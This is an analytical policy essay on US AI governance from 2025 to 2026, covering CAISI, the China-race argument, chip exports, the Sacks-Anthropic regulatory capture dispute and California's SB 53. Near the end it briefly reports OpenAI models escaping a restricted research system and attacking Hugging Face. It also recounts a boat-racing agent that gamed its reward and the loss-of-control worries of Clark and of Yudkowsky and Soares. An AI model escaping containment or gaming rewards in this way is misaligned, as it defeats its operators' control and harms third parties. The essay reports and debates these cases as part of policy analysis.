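The administration also went beyond its plan in response to events. Whitford and Dress wrote in *One year in, US security response tests AI Action Plan* (July 2026) that leaps in AI's cyber and autonomous abilities had made the plan's emphasis on national security seem "prescient". But they found that the White House's handling of security weaknesses had "veered" from the plan and unsettled the market. In June 2026 Trump had signed a new order on frontier models. Some of its tasks resemble those in the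 Biden order he had revoked, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, although the new order does not require a licence.

More than a dozen of the plan's recommendations assign work to CAISI. The centre's director, Chris Fall, resigned in July 2026 after three months (Ana-Maria Stanciuc, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*, 2026). In June, the House Science Committee (2026) had drafted a bill to establish a "Center for AI Security and Innovation" at NIST by law, which would make it harder for a Commerce Secretary to remake the body at will.

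By October it had another new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing The Information, reported that the administration was planning to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. A senior Commerce official said that Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross six months earlier to help manage the centre.

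PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported in November that the centre's officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about their independence. Closer supervision might help the President act faster on a dangerous test result. It would also give Kratsios, who signed a plan for AI dominance, more say over the people who decide whether American models are dangerous. The public would find it hard to tell which effect the supervision had, because the centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

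## The argument that regulation would lose the AI race to China

Opponents of AI regulation often argue that it would let China overtake the United States. This argument can persuade even people who fear AI, because they may still want Americans to build it first.

Marc Andreessen made the argument near the end of his 2023 essay, where he borrowed Ronald Reagan's Cold War strategy, "We win, they lose", and wrote that the West should "lean into AI as hard as we possibly can". Trump posted in November 2025 that without one federal standard "China will easily catch us in the AI race". At Davos two months later, Sacks imagined 1,200 different state AI laws and said, "I worry that we could lose the AI race" (Bove, 2026, *America could ‘lose the AI race’ because of too much ‘pessimism’*). When the columnist Ross Douthat asked Vance in May 2025 whether the government could pause AI if it seemed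 to be getting out of control, Vance said he didn't know, because China might carry on and leave Americans "all enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I."

In June 2026, after leaving his White House post, Sacks said the US was "only six to nine months ahead of China", so "every month counts". Fox Business' *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China* also quotes his fear that a "moral panic" would make Americans overreact and "hand this incredible technology to China".

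Set out in full, the argument has four premises:

1. The country that leads in AI gains a lasting advantage.
2. The American lead over China is short.
3. Regulation would cost American developers months.
4. The safety gained is worth less than the months lost.

The conclusion is that the United States should regulate AI developers very lightly or not at all. There is good evidence that the US lead over China is short. The other premises are much weaker, at least when applied to the safety laws that states have passed.

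### What the leader would win

A lead could last and grow if the best model helped its developer build the next one. But in August 2025 Sacks rejected the idea of such a rapid take-off. If he was right, a country six months ahead has better products for six months, until its rivals catch up. That benefit is worth having, but it is modest support for the claim that every month counts.

Sacks and Krishnan have also described winning as market share, with most of the world running on American chips and models. This advantage could last, because a bank or hospital that has built its systems on one country's technology will find it expensive to switch. But customers don't always choose the most capable model. In July 2026 the Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which ranked above Anthropic's Opus 4.8 in one popular comparison and cost 40% less. Moonshot also planned to publish the model's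 weights so that customers could run it themselves. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) pointed out that such a model may suit many companies and governments better than the world's best one. A law that makes developers publish safety plans has little effect on a model's price, the cost of switching, or whether customers can run the model themselves.

The military case is stronger. According to Reuters' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026), the US government restricts chip sales to keep the Chinese military from benefiting. In a conflict, a few months' lead in finding software flaws could matter a great deal, even if it didn't last.

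People who do expect a take-off have the best reason to think that a small lead could be decisive. They also have the best reason to worry about losing control, since a system that rapidly improved itself would leave its developer little time to notice a mistake. Sacks can't easily rely on their argument that a small lead matters while dismissing their worry about control.

### How far ahead American models are

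One of two common ways to measure the gap is to ask how long Chinese developers take to match a score that an American model has already reached. Epoch AI, a research group, does this with an index that combines many benchmarks. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) uses a similar method in its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro (CAISI, 2026) and its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026). Britain's AI Security Institute has applied the idea to hacking alone, according to the newsletter Import AI (2026).

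The other way to measure the gap is to calculate the percentage difference between the latest scores. Stanford University's AI Index does this, according to Business Today (2026), as do the Bloomberg Intelligence analysts cited in *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026).

| Measured by | Chinese models | Period | American lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | The best at each time | 2023 to 2025 | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
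| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | April 2026 | About 8 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | June 2026 | About 6 months overall, 4 in hacking |
| AI Security Institute | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, hacking only | 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Stanford AI Index | The best | March 2026 | 2.7% |
| Bloomberg Intelligence | The best | June 2026 | 6% |

CAISI used a method from exam scoring that treats each model as a student with ability θ and each task as a question with difficulty δ. The chance that the model solves the task is 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)), which is one half when ability equals difficulty. CAISI estimated each model's ability from thousands of results, giving equal weight to hacking, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics.

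On the resulting scale, a gap of 400 points means the higher-scoring model's odds of solving a task are ten times the other's. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5 had about fourteen times the odds. If DeepSeek's model solved a task half the time, GPT-5.5 would solve it about 93% of the time. The American model closest in score to DeepSeek's was GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier.

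DeepSeek's own results put its model only about two months behind. CAISI attributes the difference to the choice of tests. On three mathematics contests, DeepSeek V4 Pro came within three points of GPT-5.5. But on PortBench, a private test in which models rewrite programs in another programming language, DeepSeek's model scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. Developers can't train on questions they haven't seen, so scores on private tests are harder to inflate. CAISI belongs to a government that wants to show American dominance, but it chose its tests before seeing the results, and the British institute's figures are similar.

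The small percentages are harder to interpret. Rogelberg (2026) explains that Stanford's finding relies on scores from Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and vote for the one they prefer. Two models can please users equally while differing greatly on long technical tasks. Converting a percentage into months also requires knowing how fast scores are rising.

How Kimi K3 compares with the leading American models depends on the task. It beat them in Arena's tests of front-end coding, the part of programming that deals with what users see. But *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), published a week after the model's release, found it well behind them in hacking. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 completed 17 of 32 steps on average, while the best American models completed 28.5. On a set of 41 browser flaws, Kimi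 K3 never managed to run code of its own choosing, the most serious result an attacker can achieve, while the best American models did so about 20 times.

Estimates still varied widely that autumn. The state newspaper China Daily put the gap at about 3% in *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), while Ahmed (2026) warned in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that it could reach nine months. Sacks's figure of six to nine months is therefore reasonable for overall ability, but it slightly overstates the American lead in hacking.

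### What safety rules cost in time and money

The laws in California and New York don't make developers wait for permission to release a model. Complying mainly takes staff time to write safety plans and report incidents. In 2024 the Commerce Department proposed quarterly reporting rules under Biden's AI order, and estimated that they would take all the affected companies together about 5,000 hours a year, the work of two or three full-time employees. The estimate left out the safety tests themselves, but the leading developers already run such tests.

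Suppose a developer just above New York's $500 million revenue threshold hired twenty people to comply, at $500,000 each. It would spend $10 million a year, or about 2% of its revenue. Shareholders could object to the expense, but it would not put the company months behind.

A compulsory test before release would take more time. If a law delayed every release by thirty days (the period in the May 2026 agreement that Krishnan helped broker) and developers could do no other work while they waited, each test would use up 11% of a nine-month lead or 17% of a six-month one. A company that released four major models a year would lose four months a year. China would catch up in eighteen months if the lead was six months, and in a little over two years if it was nine.

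But developers can start training the next model while officials test the last one, and testers can begin before training has finished. In that case, customers get every model thirty days late, but the delay doesn't grow from one model to the next, and the developer's research barely slows.

Releasing a model later can also slow Chinese competitors. Anthropic has accused Moonshot and other Chinese companies of distillation, which here means training a model on millions of answers from a better one. According to The Decoder, Kratsios made the same accusation against Moonshot. If the accusations are true, some Chinese developers can't copy an American model's abilities until the public has access to it. California's law also requires large developers to describe how they protect unreleased weights from theft, so some safety rules help preserve the American lead.

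Sacks's argument is strongest against what he called "an FDA for AI". The FDA, the American medicines regulator, aims to complete a standard review of a new drug in ten months. A wait that long for every model could use up the entire US lead over China. That is a good reason to reject such an approval system, but the state laws don't create one.

### Whether the safety is worth the delay

A rule that makes the US more likely to lose its AI lead to China can still be worthwhile if it prevents something bad enough. Suppose an AI catastrophe would be ten times as bad as losing the lead. A rule that raised the chance of losing the lead by one percentage point would then be worth having if it cut the chance of catastrophe by more than a tenth of a percentage point.

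Here the argument depends on dismissing existential risk. Sacks told Fox Business that AI had become "the new climate change", an "imminent catastrophe" that supposedly required government intervention although there was "very little evidence to support it", but he said he was open to evidence. In the same interview he described Mythos, an Anthropic model, as "at the level of a cyber weapon", which is some evidence that a model can be dangerous enough to warrant testing before release.

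A better reason to doubt the value of American rules, even for people who take the danger seriously, is that Chinese developers publish the weights of many of their best models. Anyone who downloads a model can remove its safeguards, and the developer can't recall it. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models from any country had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January 2026. Even if a law stopped American models from helping hackers, a Chinese model that would help them might be available a few months later.

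Those months still have some value because banks and software companies can use them to find and repair flaws before criminals have the same tools. The point about waiting is also weaker when the risk is losing control of an AI system. If an American company's most advanced system evades its operators, the existence of a weaker Chinese model does not reduce the damage.

### How China regulates its own developers

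Some Chinese companies need official approval of a kind that no American law requires, though people who make this argument often assume that China lets its developers do as they please. Under rules in force since August 2023, a company must pass a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator, before it offers the Chinese public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion. The regulator had registered 302 services by the end of 2024. Since September 2025, companies have also had to label AI-generated content.

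The main purpose of China's AI rules is political control. The 2023 rules require AI services to uphold "core socialist values". Under a 2024 technical standard, companies are to prepare at least 2,000 test questions on thirty-one kinds of risk, beginning with threats to the political system. A model must refuse at least 95% of the questions on a forbidden list and no more than 5% of those on a permitted list.

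Approval can take months. Baidu presented its chatbot Ernie Bot in March 2023 but didn't open it to the general public until the end of August. Chinese developers went on to narrow the gap with American ones, although a five-month delay should have been disastrous by the reasoning Sacks applies to America.

An accelerationist could reply that the Chinese rules don't restrict the important work. They exempt research and services that the Chinese public can't use, so a company can train a frontier model without waiting for the regulator. This is fair, but it also means a government can regulate AI quite heavily without slowing research if it designs the rules carefully.

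China has done less about catastrophic risk. Its government published a safety framework in September 2025 that discusses loss of control, but companies don't have to follow it. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biological questions more often than American models did. The model also never refused in ten tests that asked it to develop working attacks on software. Sacks is right to the extent that Americans can't count on Beijing to protect them from these dangers.

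### Chip sales and the consistency of the argument

Sacks supported selling China the chips it needs to catch up, although the United States should be reluctant to sell them if every month of its lead counts.

Nvidia designed the H20 chip to comply with American export limits. The Trump administration halted its sale to China in April 2025 and allowed it again three months later, according to Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. In December 2025 Trump also approved sales of the H200, in return for a quarter of the revenue. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimated that the H200 was almost six times as powerful as the H20.

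Sacks argued that the H20 was an old design and that refusing to sell it would hand the Chinese market to Huawei, Nvidia's main Chinese competitor. Huawei could then use the profits to compete abroad. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said more crudely that he wanted Chinese developers to get "addicted to the American technology stack". This argument fits Sacks's view that winning means gaining market share, but it is hard to reconcile with his warning that the US lead is only six to nine months and that every month counts.

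The chip figures support his critics. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 72% of the AI computing power sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China makes itself. Huawei would produce less than 4% as much as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps 1% by 2028 if it couldn't buy foreign memory chips. Huawei is therefore unlikely to take over the world market soon, even if it gains Nvidia's Chinese customers.

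Epoch's researchers also estimated that smugglers had brought China the equivalent of 660,000 Nvidia H100 chips by the end of 2025, though the true figure could be from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is about a third of China's computing power, which implies a total of roughly two million H100 equivalents. The H200 has about the same processing speed as the H100 and more memory, so every 100,000 H200s sold to China would add about 5% to its computing power.

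Nobody can say exactly how many months that is worth. Chinese developers have partly made up for scarce chips with more efficient methods, but they clearly still feel the shortage. In 2024 DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said that export bans troubled his company more than money did. In 2025 Anthropic alone spent more than ten times as much on computing as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). Shipping chips to Chinese developers directly eases their shortage, whereas a safety report in California takes an American developer some staff time.

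China's response also undermined Sacks's plan. In the summer of 2025, Chinese officials questioned Nvidia about possible back doors in the H20 and discouraged companies from buying it. That December, Sacks acknowledged that China was "rejecting our chips", apparently because it wanted to make its own. Beijing also held up the H200 before approving a first batch of imports in January 2026. It seems to have wanted enough American chips to keep its developers competitive without making them dependent on those chips. When Congress proposed tighter limits in July, Beijing denounced them as a threat to global supply chains (Chow 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

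Those limits came largely from Trump's own party. Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, added his AI OVERWATCH Act to the Senate version of the annual defence bill, as WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026) reported. Nvidia and AMD lobbied the White House to remove or soften the chip provisions, according to Mills's *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD* (2026).

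The companies' position weakened in November. Jensen Huang stepped down as Nvidia's chief executive after reports of a relationship with a businesswoman whom American authorities suspect of spying for China. Beijing has denied she is a spy. Members of both parties then demanded tougher controls, and Reuters' *Nvidia Spy Allegations Likely To Spur Laws To Tighten China's Access* (2026) listed three chip measures Congress might include in the defence bill. Besides Banks's act, lawmakers were promoting bills to make companies track where their chips go, to press allies to restrict sales of chipmaking equipment, and to stop Chinese companies from renting Nvidia chips in foreign data centres.

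Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed the chip measures on 3 December, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) describes him as the last lawmaker whose approval the plan needed. The bill, which Congress had not yet passed, would ban sales to China of chips as good as Nvidia's Blackwell, the generation after the H200, for at least eighteen months. The administration could still approve sales of the H200, which Sacks had defended, case by case. Lawmakers may revisit those sales, since the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee expects more questions about Nvidia's Chinese sales in 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Meeks Says Nvidia’s Advanced-Chip Sales to China Face More Scrutiny in 2027* (2026).

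### Other answers to Chinese competition

Dario Amodei of Anthropic wants the United States to regulate AI and stay ahead of China. He compared selling H200s to China with "selling nuclear weapons to North Korea" and has said he is "deeply uncomfortable" with AI companies governing themselves. The two positions support each other, because if stricter export controls stretched the lead to a year, a thirty-day test would use at most 8% of it. However, American developers might use the extra time to race one another and spend none of it on safety. Amodei also has a commercial motive, since Anthropic would profit from weaker Chinese rivals.

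Others would rather negotiate an agreement that binds both countries, which would directly address Vance's worry that China would carry on if America paused. Joe Biden and Xi Jinping set a small precedent in November 2024, when they agreed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Limits on training frontier models would be much harder to agree on, because each side would want proof that the other was complying. Inspectors could look for the large data centres that such training needs, and chips that report their location would help. But the scale of chip smuggling suggests that either government could hide much computing power, and better algorithms keep reducing the amount a developer needs.

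The most pessimistic critics think no country can win the race. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that nobody knows how to control a superintelligent AI, so it would kill people everywhere, whichever country built it. If they are right, beating China would only bring the disaster sooner. Many researchers think they are far too certain. But Yudkowsky and Soares do identify an assumption in the case for racing, which is that the winner will be able to control what it has built. An American lead makes the world safer only if American developers use it to make sure they can control their systems.

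## The accusation that Anthropic used safety fears to capture regulators

David Sacks says Dario Amodei wants the government to regulate AI because regulation would benefit Anthropic. In October 2025, while he was still the White House AI czar, Sacks accused the company of spreading fear to win rules that would hold back smaller rivals. Amodei denied it, and the two were still at odds at the end of November 2026.

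### How regulatory capture works

The economist George Stigler set out the theory of regulatory capture in 1971. He argued that industries often want regulation, because a government can do things for them that they can't do themselves, such as keeping out new competitors. A licence whose cost is trivial for a large company may ruin a small one. If a large company can't avoid regulation, it may also try to make the rules too weak to restrain it.

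Few politicians would openly vote to protect a company from competition, so the company benefits from allies who have a nobler reason to want the same law. Another economist, Bruce Yandle, made this point in 1983 with the story of the Baptists and bootleggers, in which sincere campaigners make a ban respectable and other people profit from it.

Marc Andreessen applied the story to AI and expected the bootleggers to get what they wanted. He thought the big American banks had done so after the 2008 financial crisis, when they grew larger under reforms meant to restrain them. Vice President Vance hinted at the same suspicion in Paris when he said that incumbents were often the most eager for regulation.

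### Clark's essay and the replies to Sacks

The dispute began with a speech that Jack Clark, Anthropic's co-founder and head of policy, published on 13 October 2025. In *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear*, Clark (2025) compared humanity to a child who sees shapes in a dark bedroom, turns on the light and finds real creatures instead of a pile of clothes. He wrote that AI was "a real and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine".

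Clark's example was a boat-racing game that he and Amodei had written about in 2016, when both worked at OpenAI. Researchers there trained a program to get a high score, and it learned to drive in circles, repeatedly setting its boat on fire, because this earned more points than finishing the race. Clark thought developers of language models still had this problem, because they reward what they can measure and a model may earn the reward by doing something they didn't want. He also worried that AI was starting to help design its successors.

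His proposals were mild by comparison. He wanted the public to force companies to publish information about jobs, child safety and AI systems that behave in unintended ways. But he also said that a public crisis gives policymakers "air cover for more ambitious things", which a suspicious reader could take as a plan to exploit such a crisis.

Sacks replied on X the next day that Anthropic was running "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and was "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem". Pietsch (2025) reported both remarks for Bloomberg in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*.

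Elon Musk endorsed Sacks with a single word. Sriram Krishnan, then a White House adviser, shared one of Sacks's posts and complained of an "AI safety industrial complex". He accused safety groups of using their influence in California to "sneak in AI laws for the entire country", according to *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration* (Nolan, 2025).

The Decoder reported that Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said Anthropic agreed with the administration on many issues. Reid Hoffman, an investor and LinkedIn co-founder, called Anthropic "one of the good guys". He acknowledged that his venture capital firm, Greylock, had invested in the company. Sacks responded by calling Hoffman a leading funder of "lawfare and dirty tricks" against Trump, which didn't address whether Hoffman was right about Anthropic.

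Amodei replied in more detail a week later in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (2025). He wrote that Anthropic preferred a federal standard and had supported California's SB 53 only because Congress was too slow. He argued that it would make no sense for Anthropic to harm start-ups, because they were among its most important customers. He added that the law exempted companies with revenue below $500 million and that Anthropic had proposed an early version of the exemption.

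### The "DMV for AI"

The argument resumed in August 2026 on *All-In*, Sacks's podcast. The investor Gavin Baker said people he trusted had heard Amodei predict that Anthropic might one day be the only private company in the world. *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Anthropic's communications chief called this "complete and utter nonsense". Sacks repeated his accusation of regulatory capture.

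Amodei then defended himself on X, saying people in Silicon Valley were too quick to treat all regulation as regulatory capture, when fair institutions can also take power away from large companies. He said Anthropic tried to design rules that slowed down the leading developers, including itself, and gave smaller ones an advantage. For example, he said, the testing it had recommended to the government was more rigorous for frontier models than for weaker ones.

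Sacks replied that a regulator would be "a DMV for AI", after the state motor vehicle departments that Americans associate with long queues. He said models would wait for approval while China carried on without the same constraints. He also wrote that Amodei thought frontier AI "too powerful to distribute", whereas he thought it "too powerful to centralize". Both men therefore believe the technology is extremely powerful, but Sacks wants to spread it among more companies.

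His complaint about queues has some merit as an objection to compulsory testing before release, but not to SB 53, which requires no approval. Kahn added that many industries thrive under safety rules. San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants, all of which must comply with food safety and labour laws.

A month later, after Amodei and other executives had called for caution, Sacks said the alarm was "becoming a panic" (CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*). Amodei had asked for an antitrust exemption so that rival developers could discuss slowing down together. Sacks said making a safe product was a basic duty that the companies seemed to be bargaining over, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *白宫科技顾问抨击美AI巨头* (2026), which relayed a Bloomberg interview. But he was willing to accept truly independent audits and some rules on transparency, which is most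 of what SB 53 requires.

### Whom California's law covers

If Anthropic backed SB 53 to hold back small competitors, the law should burden them more than it burdens Anthropic. The law defines a "frontier developer" as a company that trains a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, and a "large frontier developer" as one that, with its affiliates, also has more than $500 million in annual revenue.

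| Duty under SB 53 | Model below 10^26 operations | Model above 10^26, revenue up to $500 million | Model above 10^26, revenue over $500 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish basic facts about each new frontier model | No | Yes | Yes |
| Report critical safety incidents to the state | No | Yes | Yes |
| Let staff report catastrophic dangers without punishment | No | Yes | Yes |
| Publish a safety framework and follow it | No | No | Yes |
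| Publish summaries of catastrophic risk assessments | No | No | Yes |
| Pay fines of up to $1 million per violation | No | No | Yes |

Amodei exaggerated slightly when he said that companies below the revenue threshold were completely exempt, since those in the middle column have some duties. But few start-ups will ever be in that column. An Nvidia H100 chip can perform about 10^15 operations a second, and developers typically get perhaps 40% of that in practice. At $2 an hour per chip, 10^26 operations would cost about $140 million. For a start-up that can afford such a training run, publishing a page about the model would be a small expense. A start-up that builds a product on Anthropic's or OpenAI's models has no duties under SB 53.

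So SB 53 is weak evidence for Sacks's accusation. Anthropic had published its own safety framework since 2023, and the law required its large competitors to do the same. That may have given Anthropic an advantage over OpenAI or Google, but it doesn't shut out start-ups.

Anthropic's caution about SB 1047, California's stricter 2024 bill, also fits poorly with the accusation. Amodei says the company was ambivalent about the bill and objected to its lower threshold, while Gizmodo's *Trump AI Czar Is Trying to Take Down Anthropic AI* says it opposed the measure. A company that wanted rules only it could afford might have been more enthusiastic. But SB 1047 would have bound Anthropic too, so its reluctance doesn't prove that it cared about start-ups.

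There is also little evidence that Anthropic was "principally responsible" for state regulation. Colorado's AI law and many other state measures have little to do with the catastrophic risks Anthropic warns about. Anthropic was the only major developer to back SB 53 before it passed, but Gizmodo notes that OpenAI said it was "pleased" with the result and that Meta called it a step in the right direction.

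### What each side stood to gain

Anthropic has enough money to benefit from expensive rules. Its annual revenue rate grew from $7 billion in October 2025 to a reported $65 billion in August 2026. Compliance costs of $10 million a year would take 2% of revenue from a company at California's threshold, but only about 0.015% from Anthropic. Stigler's theory depends on differences like this, but California's revenue threshold removes most of the gap.

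The request for an antitrust exemption deserves more suspicion, because antitrust law exists partly to stop market leaders from agreeing not to compete. Dave Karpf, who studies the writings of technology executives, pointed out that Anthropic was leading the AI race and preparing to go public when Amodei proposed slowing the race down. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he granted that the concern might be genuine but doubted that the industry should police itself. Amodei answers that slowing only the best models would let challengers catch up. That would be true if the companies kept the agreement narrow and outsiders could check that they had.

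Anthropic's business may also affect its view of the danger of open models, since they compete with the models it sells. In July 2026 Sacks argued that treating Chinese open models as stolen property would "put a dagger through the heart" of American open-source development, and said that Anthropic "doesn't want to have the competition". He gave the examples of two American start-ups, Thinking Machines and Cursor, which had built on the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 (ChinaTechNews, *David Sacks Warns Anthropic Doesn't Want Competition*, 2026). Amodei says he wants rules that leave room for open models while dealing with their particular risks.

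The accusers had money at stake as well. Craft Ventures, Sacks's firm, had hundreds of investments tied to AI. In July 2025 it funded Vultron, which makes AI tools for federal contractors, and Vultron's announcement mentioned that a White House AI adviser had co-founded Craft. Most start-ups of this kind don't train frontier models, so repealing SB 53 would save them little. They would gain more from cheap open models and from avoiding broader laws like Colorado's. Musk's xAI competes directly with Anthropic and, unlike most of Craft's investments, builds frontier models.

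### The leaked bill and the computing threshold

The best evidence that Anthropic was acting in its own interest appeared a year after Sacks's first post. On 16 October 2026, Politico published a draft federal AI safety bill that the company had been circulating in Congress. The bill would have overridden the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois, and required outside evaluators to assess developers. But according to Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, evaluators could certify themselves, and the government could never set standards for them. Charlie Bullock of LawAI predicted that evaluators would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits.

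The Commerce Department would have had to persuade a federal judge before it could stop a dangerous model. The judge would give no special weight to the department's opinion or the evaluator's, and would have to consider the harm that blocking the model might do to its developer. The model would also have had to threaten more than $1 billion of damage or more than fifty deaths or serious injuries (TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion*). Anthropic took those figures from California's law, where they help determine which dangers developers must plan for. They protect the developer much more when they are a condition for stopping a model.

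Anthony Cimino, who runs Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied that the draft bill did not contain everything the company wanted and that some members of Congress would not vote for a safety law unless it limited state regulation. He promised to revise the section on state laws and agreed that the risk thresholds probably needed another look. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Mowshowitz (2026) prints Cimino's defence and argues that the company seemed to be putting its business interests first.

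Sacks, by contrast, warned that the draft's frontier threshold of 10^25 operations would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). He allowed that some of the draft's ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies.

He made the same objection on 30 November, after Amodei published a letter asking Congress for five kinds of AI regulation. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reported a chilly reception outside Anthropic. Sacks said leading models used about 10^27 operations, so a threshold of 10^25 was a hundred times too low and would burden smaller developers (EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*). Developers rarely publish these figures, so the real gap may be smaller.

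This is a better argument than his attack on SB 53. At the prices used above, 10^25 operations would cost about $14 million, which a well-funded start-up can afford, and the cost falls as chips improve. Safety can be a good reason for a lower threshold, since developers keep building more capable models with the same computing power. But if Anthropic wants to protect start-ups, it should pair that threshold with a revenue exemption like California's.

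Sacks thought the draft covered too many companies, while safety advocates thought it would rarely stop a dangerous model. Both could be right, and a law with both faults would benefit a large developer. The draft is therefore more consistent with capture than SB 53 is, although it shows Anthropic asking for weak enforcement, whereas Sacks had accused the company of using fear to obtain harsh rules.

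### Why a motive would not settle the question

Even if Sacks proved that Anthropic wanted to hurt its competitors, that would not show that its warnings were false. Bootleggers profited from Prohibition, but that did not change the fact that alcohol caused liver disease. A company's financial motive is a good reason to distrust claims that outsiders can't check, and therefore to make the company publish its evidence.

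Some of the evidence that developers can lose control of their models comes from OpenAI, a competitor with no interest in helping Anthropic win the argument. In July 2026 OpenAI's models escaped from a restricted research system and attacked Hugging Face, another AI company. Kahn reported that OpenAI then paused some of its training for two weeks.

Clark and Amodei wrote in 2016 about an AI that drove a boat in circles to collect points instead of finishing the race. This was years before they co-founded Anthropic or had a product that regulation could protect, which suggests their concern is sincere. It doesn't rule out self-interest, because someone can believe a regulation is needed and also profit from it.

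People can share Sacks's suspicion and still reject his conclusion. In *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, published in *The New Republic*, Noah (2026) called Trump a fool for saying that no regulation was needed, but did not want to leave the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI. If the danger is that companies will write their own rules, Congress can consult people outside those companies when it drafts them.

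### The government's treatment of Anthropic in 2026

Shortly after Sacks's first accusation, Bloomberg suggested that his criticism had fuelled federal scrutiny of Anthropic. "Nothing could be further from the truth," Sacks wrote, noting that the White House had recently approved the company's Claude app for government use. Anthropic also had a $200 million agreement with the Pentagon at the time. Relations were still poor enough that Amodei spent a day in early December meeting officials and senators to repair them, according to Jones (2025) in *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei on relationship-repair tour in DC*.

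The worst clash, in February 2026, was over military use. Anthropic would not let the Pentagon use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. Trump told federal agencies to stop using the company's products, and the Pentagon moved to label it a supply-chain risk. The disagreement went back further than Sacks's post. Anthropic had already turned down requests from federal law enforcement to use its models for domestic surveillance, according to a Semafor report cited in Quartz's *Tensions are brewing between Anthropic and the White House over AI regulation*. The two sides were arguing about contract terms, though resentment over regulation may have made a compromise harder.

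In June the administration temporarily restricted foreign access to Anthropic's Fable 5 model. Sacks had left his White House job by then. The limits also applied to OpenAI (Combs, 2026, *Trump's Anthropic and OpenAI restrictions come under fire*), which he had not accused of running a capture strategy. Executives who had backed Trump's deregulation complained that the improvised crackdown was worse than anything Biden had proposed, according to *Silicon Valley paid to kill AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026). By August, Amodei was welcoming reports that the administration planned to test frontier models before release.

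No reliable report shows that Sacks's accusation caused any of these measures. The clashes may have changed what Anthropic asked for. Hashim thinks the company's draft bill made it so hard for the government to block a model because the administration had treated Anthropic unpredictably and the company wanted to protect itself.

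## The December 2025 executive order against state AI laws

On 11 December 2025 Trump signed an executive order directing federal agencies to fight state AI laws, mainly by suing states and threatening to withhold their grants. Congress had just declined, for the second time that year, to override those laws.

### The defence bill and the leaked draft

After the Senate removed the moratorium from the budget bill in July, its supporters turned to another bill that Congress could hardly refuse to pass, the National Defense Authorization Act, which sets military policy each year. The Byrd rule doesn't apply to that bill, so they no longer had to present preemption as a spending measure, but they needed Democratic votes. David Sacks and Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, led the effort and wanted to prevent regulation in New York and California, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump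 Seeks to Halt State AI Rules Vilified by Tech Industry* (2025).

News of the plan broke on 17 November (Alvarez 2025, *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks*). Trump backed it the next day. He complained in a post that "overregulation by the States" was threatening AI investment (Hendrix 2025, *White House Circulates Draft Executive Order Targeting State AI Laws*).

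On 19 November the White House circulated a draft order that would act against state AI laws without waiting for Congress. It leaked while the two parties were negotiating over the defence bill. The draft gave Sacks a part in most of the work it assigned to agencies, according to Axios' *White House floats executive order to rein in state AI laws* (2025). The Verge Today reported that critics saw it as an attempt to concentrate power in his hands. The draft gave no role to CAISI, the government body that tests AI models.

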